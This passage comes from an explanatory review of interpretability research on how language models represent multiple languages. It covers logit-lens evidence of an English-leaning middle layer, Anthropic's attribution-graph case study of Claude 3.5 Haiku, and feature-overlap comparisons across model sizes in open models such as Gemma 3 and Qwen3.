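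Their interventions suggest that the models use this space. For a sum that begins "4=1+", they added the difference between the states for "two" and "three", taken from English sentences. At the best strength, Llama then wrote "2" and completed the sum with "+1" in more than 90% of cases, so the change affected the calculation as well as the next word. Using the English words "start" and "end", they turned one-argument calls to Python's `range` function into two-argument calls in up to 67% of cases.

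English words can therefore steer computations that involve no English text. These results fit a general space with English labels better than literal translation through English, since it would be odd to say that a model translates a Python list into English and back. But most of the models had learned mainly from English, and the experiments with arithmetic and code intervened only with English words, so they cannot show whether another language would have worked equally well.

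### The middle-layer language follows the training data

If the middle layers lean towards English because of the training data, different data should change which language they lean towards. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Besides Llama-2, they used Swallow, which is Llama-2 further trained on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp, which was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Their prompts, similar to those of Wendler and colleagues, used 166 phrases in four languages. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of successive tokens at each layer.

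When the answer should be in Japanese, the lens shows English in Llama-2's middle layers, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp's. For other output languages, LLM-jp's middle layers tend to show whichever of its two main languages is more closely related to the output, so Japanese appears before Chinese answers and English before French ones. Wu and colleagues likewise found that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese words than to English ones.

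Aya-23 is a more balanced case. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the lens to its 8B version on 54 translation tasks. In English-to-Chinese translation, several languages appear in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. Across all tasks, the probabilities of eight of the thirteen languages differed significantly from those in Llama 3.1-8B. English was still the strongest, so training on 23 languages had weakened the English phase without removing it.

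| Model | Training data | Language that the lens finds in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 90% English | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama-2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese or English, depending on the output language |
| Baichuan-2 7B | mostly Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya-23-8B | 23 languages | several, with English strongest |
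| BLOOM 7B | relatively balanced | no clear language |

English therefore has no special status beyond its share of the training text. The table doesn't show whether the models use the dominant language or only store concepts near its words. An example from Zhong and colleagues suggests that they use it. They asked, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year starts. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. If the middle layers had merely stored the right concept near an English word, the lens should have returned "April" or "four". LLM-jp showed no such shift. One question is too little evidence for a general conclusion, but it shows how an English bias could affect an answer's content as well as its wording.

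### When the middle word is not a translation

Most of these studies check only whether the middle layers contain the correct answer in some language. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead looked at whichever word was most likely in those layers. When the open model OLMo-7B translates "bronchitis" from English to Chinese, the most likely token in the middle layers means "lung". For "biology", the model goes directly from the English word to the Chinese one.

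The researchers call the first pattern "semantic pivot behaviour". They suspected that it occurs when the two words rarely appear in the same document, which they could check because OLMo's training data are public. They compared words that the model translated directly with words that it translated through a pivot. From English to Chinese, the directly translated word had the higher count of shared documents in 65% of comparisons. From Chinese to Japanese the figure was 49%, no better than chance. Document counts therefore explain only part of the difference.

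They also collected words that often occur in documents with the source word and in documents with the target word. The combined probability of these words peaked at layer 28. It never exceeded 0.2, but a random set of 50 tokens would have about 0.001.

"Lung" is an idea associated with "bronchitis", not the English word for it or a language-independent concept of it. A chart that adds up only the probabilities of correct translations would leave it out. However, the classification counts any word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer as a semantic pivot, so in a translation from French to Chinese, an ordinary English translation would count too. The "lung" example avoids this problem because the source language is English. It suggests that some middle-layer states represent a group of related meanings, from which later layers select the exact word.

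### Three estimates from the same hidden state

The logit lens is only one way to estimate a model's "latent language", the language that its middle layers appear to use. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. Besides the ordinary lens, they used its trained version, the tuned lens, and a method that does not use the vocabulary at all. For each layer, they collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language, with its own centre $\mu_\ell$ and spread $\Sigma_\ell$. The probability that a new hidden state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is then

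$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{m} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

The lenses measure which words a hidden state could produce, while the Gaussian method measures which language's text the state resembles. For prompts without a single right answer, the researchers generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and labeled them with a language classifier.

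On one-word translations between languages other than English, the ordinary lens showed the familiar pattern in Llama-2-7B, where English often kept a high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the base model that did best on the study's multilingual benchmark. On exam questions in ten languages, however, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian method favoured the language of the question. The gap between the methods was widest in the third quarter of the layers in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the ordinary lens still showed a strong English signal but the hidden states already looked more like text in the language of the question.

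The methods also gave different results for where changes occur in the network. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the Gaussian method's confidence in the language fell soon after the first layers and recovered in the middle-to-late layers, as if the languages mixed early and separated again. In OLMo-2, its confidence stayed high at almost every layer. The decoding methods' results generally changed much later in the network. When the Gaussian method assigned a prompt to the wrong language, that language was sometimes English in Llama-2, but almost never in Apertus.

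The researchers repeated the comparison on ten saved checkpoints each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In Apertus, both kinds of estimate changed sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through training. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian estimate was stable from the first checkpoint, while the decoded language settled over the first 20–30% of training. The two methods rarely chose the same top language at any stage. The subject of the questions and further training to follow instructions had little effect by comparison.

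Bayazit and colleagues conclude that these methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing, and that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". They do not say that the English pivot is an illusion. Nobody can observe a model's latent language directly, so they had no correct answer to check the estimates against. They also did not intervene on any hidden states. Nearly all the models they tested were similar in size, so they could not tell whether the methods disagree more or less as models grow.

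Each method has a predictable bias. The tuned lens learns to imitate the final layer, so it should favour the output language. The Gaussian method learns from texts labelled by input language, so if a hidden state keeps a strong marker of "this text is French", the method will classify it as French even if the rest of the state encodes an English word. The ordinary lens reads mainly the small part of the state that resembles vocabulary. A strong English signal in the ordinary lens and a weak one in the Gaussian method could therefore both accurately describe the same hidden state. This combination would count against the literal English pivot, which predicts that a French prompt's middle-layer states should look like English text by any method. It is compatible with shared concepts that lean towards English words, alongside a separate record of the prompt's language.

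### Nearness to English and sharing are different quantities

Nearness to English words, which the lens measures, can vary independently of sharing, the similarity of hidden states or features for the same meaning in different languages. Suppose that the hidden state for a concept in language $\ell$ is $h_\ell = c + d_\ell$. Here $c$ is the shared part, and the language-specific parts $d_\ell$ all have the same length and are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another. The similarity between the French and Chinese states is then

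$$\cos(h_{\text{fr}}, h_{\text{zh}}) = \frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2 + |d|^2}$$

The lens's preference for the English word over the French one is

$$h_{\text{fr}} \cdot (u_{\text{en}} - u_{\text{fr}}) = c \cdot (u_{\text{en}} - u_{\text{fr}}) + d_{\text{fr}} \cdot (u_{\text{en}} - u_{\text{fr}})$$

where $u_{\text{en}}$ and $u_{\text{fr}}$ are the vectors of the two words in the unembedding matrix. These vectors don't appear in the first formula at all. Suppose that $c$ and $d$ both have length 1 in a small model, which gives a similarity of 0.5. If $c$ has length 2 in a larger model, the similarity is 0.8. But if the extra length lies in directions along which the English and French words do not differ, the lens's preference for English stays exactly the same. Conversely, $c$ could turn away from the English words without changing length, in which case the English signal would fade while sharing stayed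 constant.

Real models show this separation too. Wu and colleagues found that translations have similar middle-layer states in both BLOOM and Baichuan-2. The lens detects no dominant language in those layers of BLOOM, while those of Baichuan-2 lean towards Chinese. They also found that the language curves of 70B models looked much like those of 7B and 8B models. This similarity across sizes is compatible with Peng and Søgaard's finding that languages are better aligned in larger models.

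Confusing how often the middle layers produce English words with how much they share between languages can reverse a conclusion about model size. Schut and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B passed more words through English than Llama-3.1-70B did, and suggested that smaller models have less room for other languages. They took this as support for the hypothesis that smaller models share more between languages, the opposite of what Anthropic reports. But they had counted English words in the middle layers, and a lower count could equally mean that a larger model's shared concepts have moved away from English. The size comparison is also doubtful, because Mixtral has about twice as many parameters in total as Llama-3.1-70B, although it uses fewer for each token, and the models learned from different mixes of languages.

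## What did Anthropic find when it compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model?

Schut and colleagues based their conclusion about model size on English words in the middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues measured sharing more directly, by counting the features that fire both on a text and on its translation. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more between English, French and Chinese than a smaller model does. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model, so it is the larger of the two but was not among the largest models of its time. The count comes at the end of a case study that shows what some of the shared features do when the model is asked for the opposite of "small".

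### Drawing an attribution graph

To draw an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. They then build a copy of the model that uses the features of a cross-layer transcoder in place of the feed-forward networks. The transcoder is approximate, so they add a correction at each layer and position to make up the difference. Each correction becomes an "error node" in the graph that nobody can interpret but that influences later nodes. With the corrections and attention patterns held fixed, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

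Holding these things fixed also makes influences add up. The total input to a feature $t$, before the threshold that decides whether it fires, is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$ on this prompt. Each term in the sum is one arrow in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers need to know which nodes matter most to the answer. They take the absolute values of the arrows, rescale them so that those leading into any one node add up to one, and put them in a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other, through chains of any length, is then

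$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for smallness supplies 40% of the input to a "say large" feature, which in turn supplies half of the input to the token "grand". Through this chain, the smallness feature has an influence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on the answer, and $B$ adds up all such chains. The researchers then remove the least influential nodes. With their default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar roles.

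The result describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by switching off features in the original model. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had assigned. When they made the same change in both models, the responses were similar one layer later but differed more in later layers.

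### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt `The opposite of "small" is "` and its French and Chinese equivalents. The model's most likely answers were "large", "grand" and "大", the Chinese for "big". The three graphs have much the same structure. In each language, features for small size fire at the word for "small", and features for opposites fire in the middle layers at the last position. Both lead to features that promote words for "large" in several languages at once. Other features detect the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. These activate features that promote the word for "large" in that language.

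The researchers describe the computation as an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. Only the language differs between the three prompts. The tokeniser splits the French word "contraire" into pieces, and the French graph shows that in early layers these pieces together activate the same kind of language-independent features for opposites as the English word does.

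The researchers picked out these 27 features because they seemed independent of language. For these prompts, 20 of the 27 were active in all three languages, and 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Because of how the features were chosen, these counts do not estimate how much of the model's activity the languages share.

The graphs also leave out an important step. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which earlier positions the model attends to. The method can't explain this change because it holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues mark the step with a dotted line and call it a kind of counterexample to their approach. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add them to the graphs.

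### Changing one part at a time

If operation, operand and language are separate, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried all three changes, and they chose and labelled the groups of features before measuring any effects. Each time, they suppressed one group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and added another group from a different prompt. At a strength of 1×, the added features have the same activation as in the prompt they came from.

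| Change | Suppressed at | Added at | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | −5× | +6× | "little" | "min", the start of "minuscule" (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small to hot | −0.5× | +1.5× | "cold" | "f", the start of "froid" (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Output language | −5× | +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

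The change from "small" to "hot" is the most convincing because it required only one and a half times the normal activation in all three languages.

The researchers turned opposites into synonyms by adding features at six times their normal activation, a level they call unnatural. The answer switched at about four times the normal activation, and at a similar point in each language. Such strong activation may be needed because the transcoder captures only part of what the model represents about opposites, so the added features have to outweigh the part that the researchers did not suppress. The English, French and Chinese features for the word "opposite" also stayed active. An intervention this strong provides little evidence of how the model normally behaves. Still, an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would be unlikely to produce the beginning of a correct French synonym. As the graph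 predicted, the features for "large" also became much less active, while those for "small" did not change.

The test is also weakened because both the synonym features and the heat features came from English prompts. If the model converted a French prompt into English before working out the answer, English features would work in the French run too. The main evidence against this is that the features also fire on text in many other languages, judging by the passages the researchers inspected. Inserting features from a Chinese prompt into an English one would have been a harder test.

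For the last change, the researchers replaced the features in the first few layers that detect the text's language. The model then gave the same answer in another language, so the output language doesn't depend on how the model finds the opposite. Harrasse and colleagues made a similar change in their own models using a small set of language features in the final layers.

### Why English is the default output

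The graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku favours English in how its features connect to output words. The shared features for "large" connect directly to output tokens in several languages, but often more strongly to the English "large" and "big". To produce "grand", the model relies more on an intermediate feature that specifically promotes the French word for "large".

Unlike their French and Chinese counterparts, features that respond to an English quotation mark work mainly by suppressing other features that would push the answer away from English. For example, one English quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and discourages them in other languages, most of all in English. The English quotation-mark features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote English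 words for "large".

The shared features therefore tend to produce English unless something redirects them. This tendency concerns the step from a concept to a word, and does not mean that the model works out the opposite in English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features", especially in the middle layers, with English as the default output. This is close to Wendler and colleagues' proposal that Llama-2 has a concept space biased towards English. It also suggests why the logit lens returns English words in the middle layers of such models. The lens applies the final prediction step early, so it would pick up the strong direct connections from shared concepts to English words before the features for the output language take effect.

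Most of this evidence comes from one adjective, particularly from the graph for the English prompt. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have a default language.

### Counting the features that translations share

To see whether the pattern extends beyond opposites, the researchers drew graphs for three more prompts in the same three languages. The prompts were about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. For each prompt, a few features for the subject, the relation and the answer were active in all three languages. These features made up 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but 10–58% of the paths went through them, depending on the prompt and language. So even for such simple facts, a substantial part of the computation could run through other features.

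The researchers then measured overlap on ordinary text, without drawing any graphs. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For every version of every paragraph, they listed all features that fired anywhere in the text. If $F_\ell(x)$ is the set of features in layer $\ell$ that fire at least once in text $x$, the overlap between a text and its translation $y$ is

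$$\mathrm{IoU}_\ell(x, y) = \frac{|F_\ell(x) \cap F_\ell(y)|}{|F_\ell(x) \cup F_\ell(y)|}$$

They calculated this intersection over union separately for each paragraph, layer and pair of languages. Some features, such as those for commas, fire on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs will share some active features. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Any overlap between translations beyond this baseline must come from something that translation preserves.

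The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while features in the middle layers were more often shared between languages. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern for neurons in Llama-2. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more shared features than the smaller model. The difference between the models was larger for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese than for English and French, the pair that shared the most features in both models.

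A gain between languages with different scripts is better evidence for shared concepts than a gain between English and French. An English paragraph and its French translation share many names and technical terms with the same or similar spellings, so features that respond to particular letters or tokens will fire on both. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs doesn't correct for this, because those paragraphs mention different names. In a Chinese translation, most of the names are written in Chinese characters, so there is less overlap in spelling, though digits and some abbreviations stay the same.

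The gain for Chinese could also have occurred because Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned more Chinese, without representing English concepts any more abstractly. If the smaller model is bad at Chinese, it will often fail to recognise what a Chinese paragraph is about, so the features for the paragraph's subject won't fire and there will be less overlap with English. The researchers did not report how well either model understood the paragraphs.

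### "More than twice the proportion"

The best-known version of the result comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers that Anthropic published alongside the paper in March 2025. It says that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages compared with a smaller model. The paper refers only to "a higher degree of generalization" and gives no multiple.

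It is unclear from the summary whether "more than twice" refers to one pair of languages or an average, to the middle layers or the whole network, or to overlap before or after subtracting the baseline. The paper's figure does not settle this, because no values are printed for its curves. It shows the overlap against relative depth in the network, with one panel for each pair of languages and a vertical axis marked up to 0.3. The gap was smaller for English and French, so the claim probably fits the two pairs with Chinese better.

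The wording is also easy to misread, because intersection over union gives the shared features as a proportion of only those that fired on either of two paragraphs, a tiny part of a dictionary of millions. Anthropic presents the result as evidence that shared circuitry increases with model scale, but the experiment counted active features without testing whether they influenced any output.

Anthropic has published little about the smaller model. The figure's legend calls it an 18-layer model, and it appears to be the one that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop their method:

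| | Smaller model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | not published |
| Parameters | not published | not published |
| Training | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Largest transcoder | 10 million features | 30 million features |
| Text used to train that transcoder | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

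Pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text, and fine-tuning is the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic also trained the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku on both kinds of data, but trained the smaller model's transcoders only on pretraining data. It has not published the mix of languages in either model's training text or in the text used for the transcoders. The researchers trained several transcoders for the smaller model, the smallest with 300,000 features, and their description of the comparison doesn't specify which one they used.

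### How the feature dictionary changes the percentage

An invented example shows how much a single percentage depends on choices unrelated to the model. Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 1,000 features and share 400 of them. Together they activate 1,000 + 1,000 − 400 = 1,600 different features, so the overlap is 400 / 1,600, or 25%. If two unrelated paragraphs also activate 1,000 features each but share only 150, their overlap is 150 / 1,850, or about 8%.

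Two texts with 1,000 features each have an intersection over union of 25% if they share 400 features. In general, if each text shares a proportion $s$ of its features with the other, the intersection over union is $s/(2-s)$, which is lower than $s$ when the sets overlap only partly. This measure also exaggerates ratios, since doubling it from 12.5% to 25% corresponds to an increase in $s$ from about 22% to 40%, a factor of 1.8.

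Now suppose researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, and 100 of the 400 shared features each split into an English version and a French version. Each paragraph still activates 1,000 features, but only 300 match. The overlap falls to 300 / 1,700, or about 18%, even though the model hasn't changed.

This kind of splitting does occur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" might come next. Larger transcoders seemed to have less general features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

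Differences between the dictionaries could make the measured gap in sharing either too small or too large. Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as the smaller model's largest one. If its features are more finely split, the true gap is larger than the measured one. But a more capable model probably represents more concepts, so even a larger dictionary may have too few features to cover them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reconstruction error is nearly twice as high, which suggests that its dictionary misses more. A dictionary with too few features will tend to cover common patterns and leave out rare ones, which may include features specific to French or Chinese. In that case, the measured overlap would be too high. The published data are not enough to determine which effect is stronger, because the paper's figure has only one curve per model for each pair of languages. Repeating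 the count with several dictionary sizes for each model would show whether the gap depends on dictionary size.

The baseline affects the comparison as well. Take the 25% overlap above as the larger model's result, with 8% for unrelated paragraphs, and suppose that translations overlap by 15% in a smaller model. The ratio between the two models then depends on how the baseline enters the calculation:

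| Calculation | Larger model | Smaller model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of translations | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| After subtracting the baseline, if it is 8% in both | 17% | 7% | 2.4 |
| After subtracting the baseline, if it is 8% and 3% | 17% | 12% | 1.4 |

The same measurements can support "more than twice" or "less than 1.5 times", depending on whether the baseline is subtracted. Subtracting it makes sense for measuring how much two texts share because of their meaning, but the ratio is then very sensitive to the baseline, particularly when the smaller model's overlap is not far above it. The paper plots both models' baselines next to the overlap, which is more informative than a single ratio.

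### Longer texts overlap more

Six months later, Anthropic researchers Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) returned to the measure and reported an odd result, that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. Their report appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a series of monthly notes on preliminary work that Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. The first is that activations unrelated to meaning dominate the count. A feature might fire weakly because of model uncertainty or an imperfect dictionary, or it might respond to position in the text, and such activations accumulate as the text goes on. The second is that the model needs some context before it can represent what a text is about, so its features for the English and French versions become more alike as it processes more of the text. They initially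 favoured the second explanation because the original findings had matched their intuitions, but they decided to test it.

Anthropic compared the first sentence of each English paragraph with the first sentence of its French translation, and the last sentence with the last. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so if unrelated activations were responsible, both pairs should overlap to the same degree. The last sentences overlapped more, as the second explanation predicts. For paragraphs that were not translations of each other, the first sentences overlapped more. This also fits the second explanation, because the model has little context at the start of a text, so its internal activity will be fairly generic and become more specific to the subject as the text continues.

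These tests support the idea that context makes translations more alike inside the model, but they do not rule out the first explanation as a contributing cause. The measure counts a feature if it fires anywhere in a text, so longer texts automatically tend to show more overlap. Suppose a feature fires on half of the sentences in an English text and, independently, on half of the sentences in its French translation. For a single sentence, it has a 25% chance of firing in both languages and a 75% chance of firing in at least one, so the overlap across many such features would be about 33%. For five sentences, each feature has a 97% chance of firing at least once in a given language, and the overlap rises to about 94% purely because the text is longer. Comparing single sentences removes this effect from the test, but it does not show how much of the original trend was due to it.

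Some of the difference for unrelated texts may also arise because opening sentences often introduce different subjects in similar terms, while closing sentences vary more.

The follow-up means that no overlap percentage holds for texts in general. Both models presumably processed the same paragraphs, so length alone cannot explain the gap between them. But if a larger model makes better use of context, its advantage would be greater on long paragraphs than on single sentences. The finding of "more than twice" the overlap may therefore apply only to texts about as long as those Anthropic used. Jermyn and Gurnee did not repeat their tests on models of different sizes.

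### Two models and three languages

Comparing two models cannot show that sharing rises steadily with size, or how fast it rises. The two models also differ in training, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fine-tuning as a multilingual assistant could have increased the overlap by itself. English, French and Chinese all have large amounts of text online, so the result may not extend to languages with little training data. The French and Chinese paragraphs were machine translations, which may follow the original more closely than human translations do, and this would raise the overlap in both models.

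The case study of "small" is subject to selection bias because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present successful cases. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Prompts on which the languages use separate mechanisms might be harder to interpret and so less likely to appear in the paper. The count of shared features avoids this bias because it includes every active feature, whether or not anyone understood it. However, the count depends entirely on the transcoder and omits anything the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

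Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released the weights of either model, but in May 2025 it released tools for drawing attribution graphs of models with published weights. Studies of such models have since also found circuits shared across languages, including a study by Harrasse and colleagues of models they trained themselves.

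## Do shared features increase with size in open model families?

Several research groups have measured sharing in models with published weights and parameter counts. Together, their results do not show a steady rise with size. Within a family, the overlap between languages with plenty of training text changes little as models get larger, and one measure of it falls slightly in Qwen3. The clearest gain is for Serbian, which has far less text online. Sharing rises more consistently from one generation of models to the next than from smaller to larger models within a family.

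### One sentence in English, Russian and two Serbian scripts

The closest counterpart to Anthropic's count in open models is Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. It compares the features that fire on translations in three versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The features come from Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 3 models.

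The texts were 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. A sentence in the two scripts therefore has exactly the same words and meaning. Karne also had Claude paraphrase each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. With these versions it is possible to change one property of a text at a time. In the 27B model, the average overlap (intersection over union) across all layers was:

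| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

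Anthropic counted features that fired anywhere in a paragraph, which tends to raise the overlap of longer texts. Karne counted only features active at the last token, about 22 per sentence in a middle layer. Two sets of that size share 12 or 13 features at an overlap of 0.39, and about five at 0.13. The overlap between English and Russian peaked at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

Karne then repeated the comparison on the two smaller models, using dictionaries of the same size (16,384 features). All three models gave the same ordering of script, language and meaning, and nearly identical overlap for unrelated sentences, though the 1B model's curves were noisier. Karne takes this as a sign that the findings are robust to scale, but reports no increase and gives no averages for the smaller models. The English–Russian result therefore replicates across sizes, with no evidence that it gets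 stronger in larger models. The plotted curves could hide a modest rise, but probably not a doubling, which Karne would have had good reason to mention.

Using dictionaries of equal size removes one problem with the Claude comparison, in which the larger model also had the larger dictionary. It may create another, because a 27B model could represent many more concepts than 16,384 features can cover. Karne tested the effect of dictionary size on the 27B model alone. With 262,000 features, the curves had the same shape but were lower throughout, and this drop came entirely from the dictionary because the model was the same.

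*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that larger models separate different meanings better, and do so as well in Serbian as in English, but this doesn't show that the two languages share more features. The study measured how much features overlapped between paraphrases and between unrelated sentences, in English and both Serbian scripts, in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences widened with size, reaching 0.28 to 0.29 in all three conditions in the 27B model. It widened because unrelated sentences overlapped less. The overlap between paraphrases also fell slightly, perhaps because larger models have finer-grained features that distinguish between near-synonyms.

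### Features that fire in English and Russian but not in Serbian

Karne mainly asked whether feature labels hold in other languages. Language models wrote the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne selected features whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar, and that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation. If such a feature tracks the concept its label describes, it should also fire on the Serbian translation. The *miss rate* is the proportion of cases in which it does not.

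At layer 53 of 62 in the 27B model, these features missed reworded English 7.3% of the time and Serbian 30.1% of the time. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian, and its label gives no indication of this gap.

Karne's appendices give miss rates for the smaller models too, at similar relative depths. The figures below all use labels from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and average the two Serbian scripts:

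| Depth in the network | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| About half | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| About two thirds | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| 85–88% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

In the deepest layer tested, the 1B model's features miss Serbian more than half the time, and the 27B model's miss it about a quarter of the time. The miss rate for the original Russian sentences hardly changes with size (14.1%, 13.6% and 12.9%), and the rate for reworded English shows no trend. Increasing size brought Serbian closer to the languages that the smallest model already handled well, but did not make the features more reliable in general.

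Karne presents the smaller models only as a replication and does not test this difference. The estimate for the 1B model is imprecise (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%), but its interval does not overlap with the 12B model's (30% to 36%). Most of the gain comes between 1B and 12B. A quarter of the way into the network, the 1B model has the lowest miss rate.

In the deepest layer, the features missed Cyrillic 1.18 times as often as Latin in the 1B model, 1.33 times as often in the 12B model and 1.36 times as often in the 27B model. This ratio rose even though the miss rates for both scripts fell. The difference between the two rates stayed about the same in percentage points (8.8, 9.4 and 8.0), but the Latin rate, which is the ratio's denominator, was lower in the larger models. The confidence interval for the 1B ratio, 1.00 to 1.42, also includes the 12B and 27B ratios.

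A miss does not always mean that the model failed to recognise a concept. Karne checked 60 misses in the 27B model by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other cases, the feature must have responded to something in the English and Russian versions that the label does not cover. Karne also points out that a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one.

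Still, the pattern resembles Anthropic's result, where the larger Claude model's advantage was greater for language pairs that included Chinese than for English and French. In both cases, the extra sharing appeared where the smaller model had shared least. The same doubt also applies, because the smaller model may simply understand Serbian less well. Ruling this out requires texts that both models understand.

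### Qwen3 on problems it can solve in every language

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages. They then trained an autoencoder for each layer they examined, with at most 128 features active per token. Their measure, the *shared fraction*, is the proportion of these 128 features that are active in both of two languages at the same distance from the end of the written solution.

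Two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, belong to the same family and generation. In Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction rose from 11% at layer 16 to 62% at layer 26. In Qwen3-4B, it was between 13% and 16% at layers 21 and 22 and reached 51% at layer 34. The 4B model has more than twice the parameters, but its average over all the layers examined was about the same (28%, against 27% for the smaller model), and its highest value was lower. The range of sizes is narrow, though, and the two models had solved different sets of problems (151 and 202).

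Sharing is highest near the end of the network, whereas most studies find the peak in the middle. The choice of text may explain the difference. Bogdanov and Huang compared the last 500 tokens of each solution, and the features shared most consistently across languages responded to how solutions end. Several fired on the punctuation after the final number, and one fired on the verb before the answer, such as "is", "ist" or "es". The answer itself is a number in every language. Much of the 62% may therefore reflect a common format rather than common mathematical concepts.

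*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which covers a wider range of model sizes, found that sharing between languages declined slightly with size. It represents concepts as curved regions of hidden-state space instead of single directions, and measures how much of the concepts' activity distant languages share beyond a baseline. This excess was 0.0487 in Qwen3-4B, 0.0430 in Qwen3-8B and 0.0392 in Qwen3-32B. It was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text.

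The decline depends on subtracting the baseline. Before subtraction, the shared activity was higher in the 32B model than in the 4B model:

| Model | Shared activity | Baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
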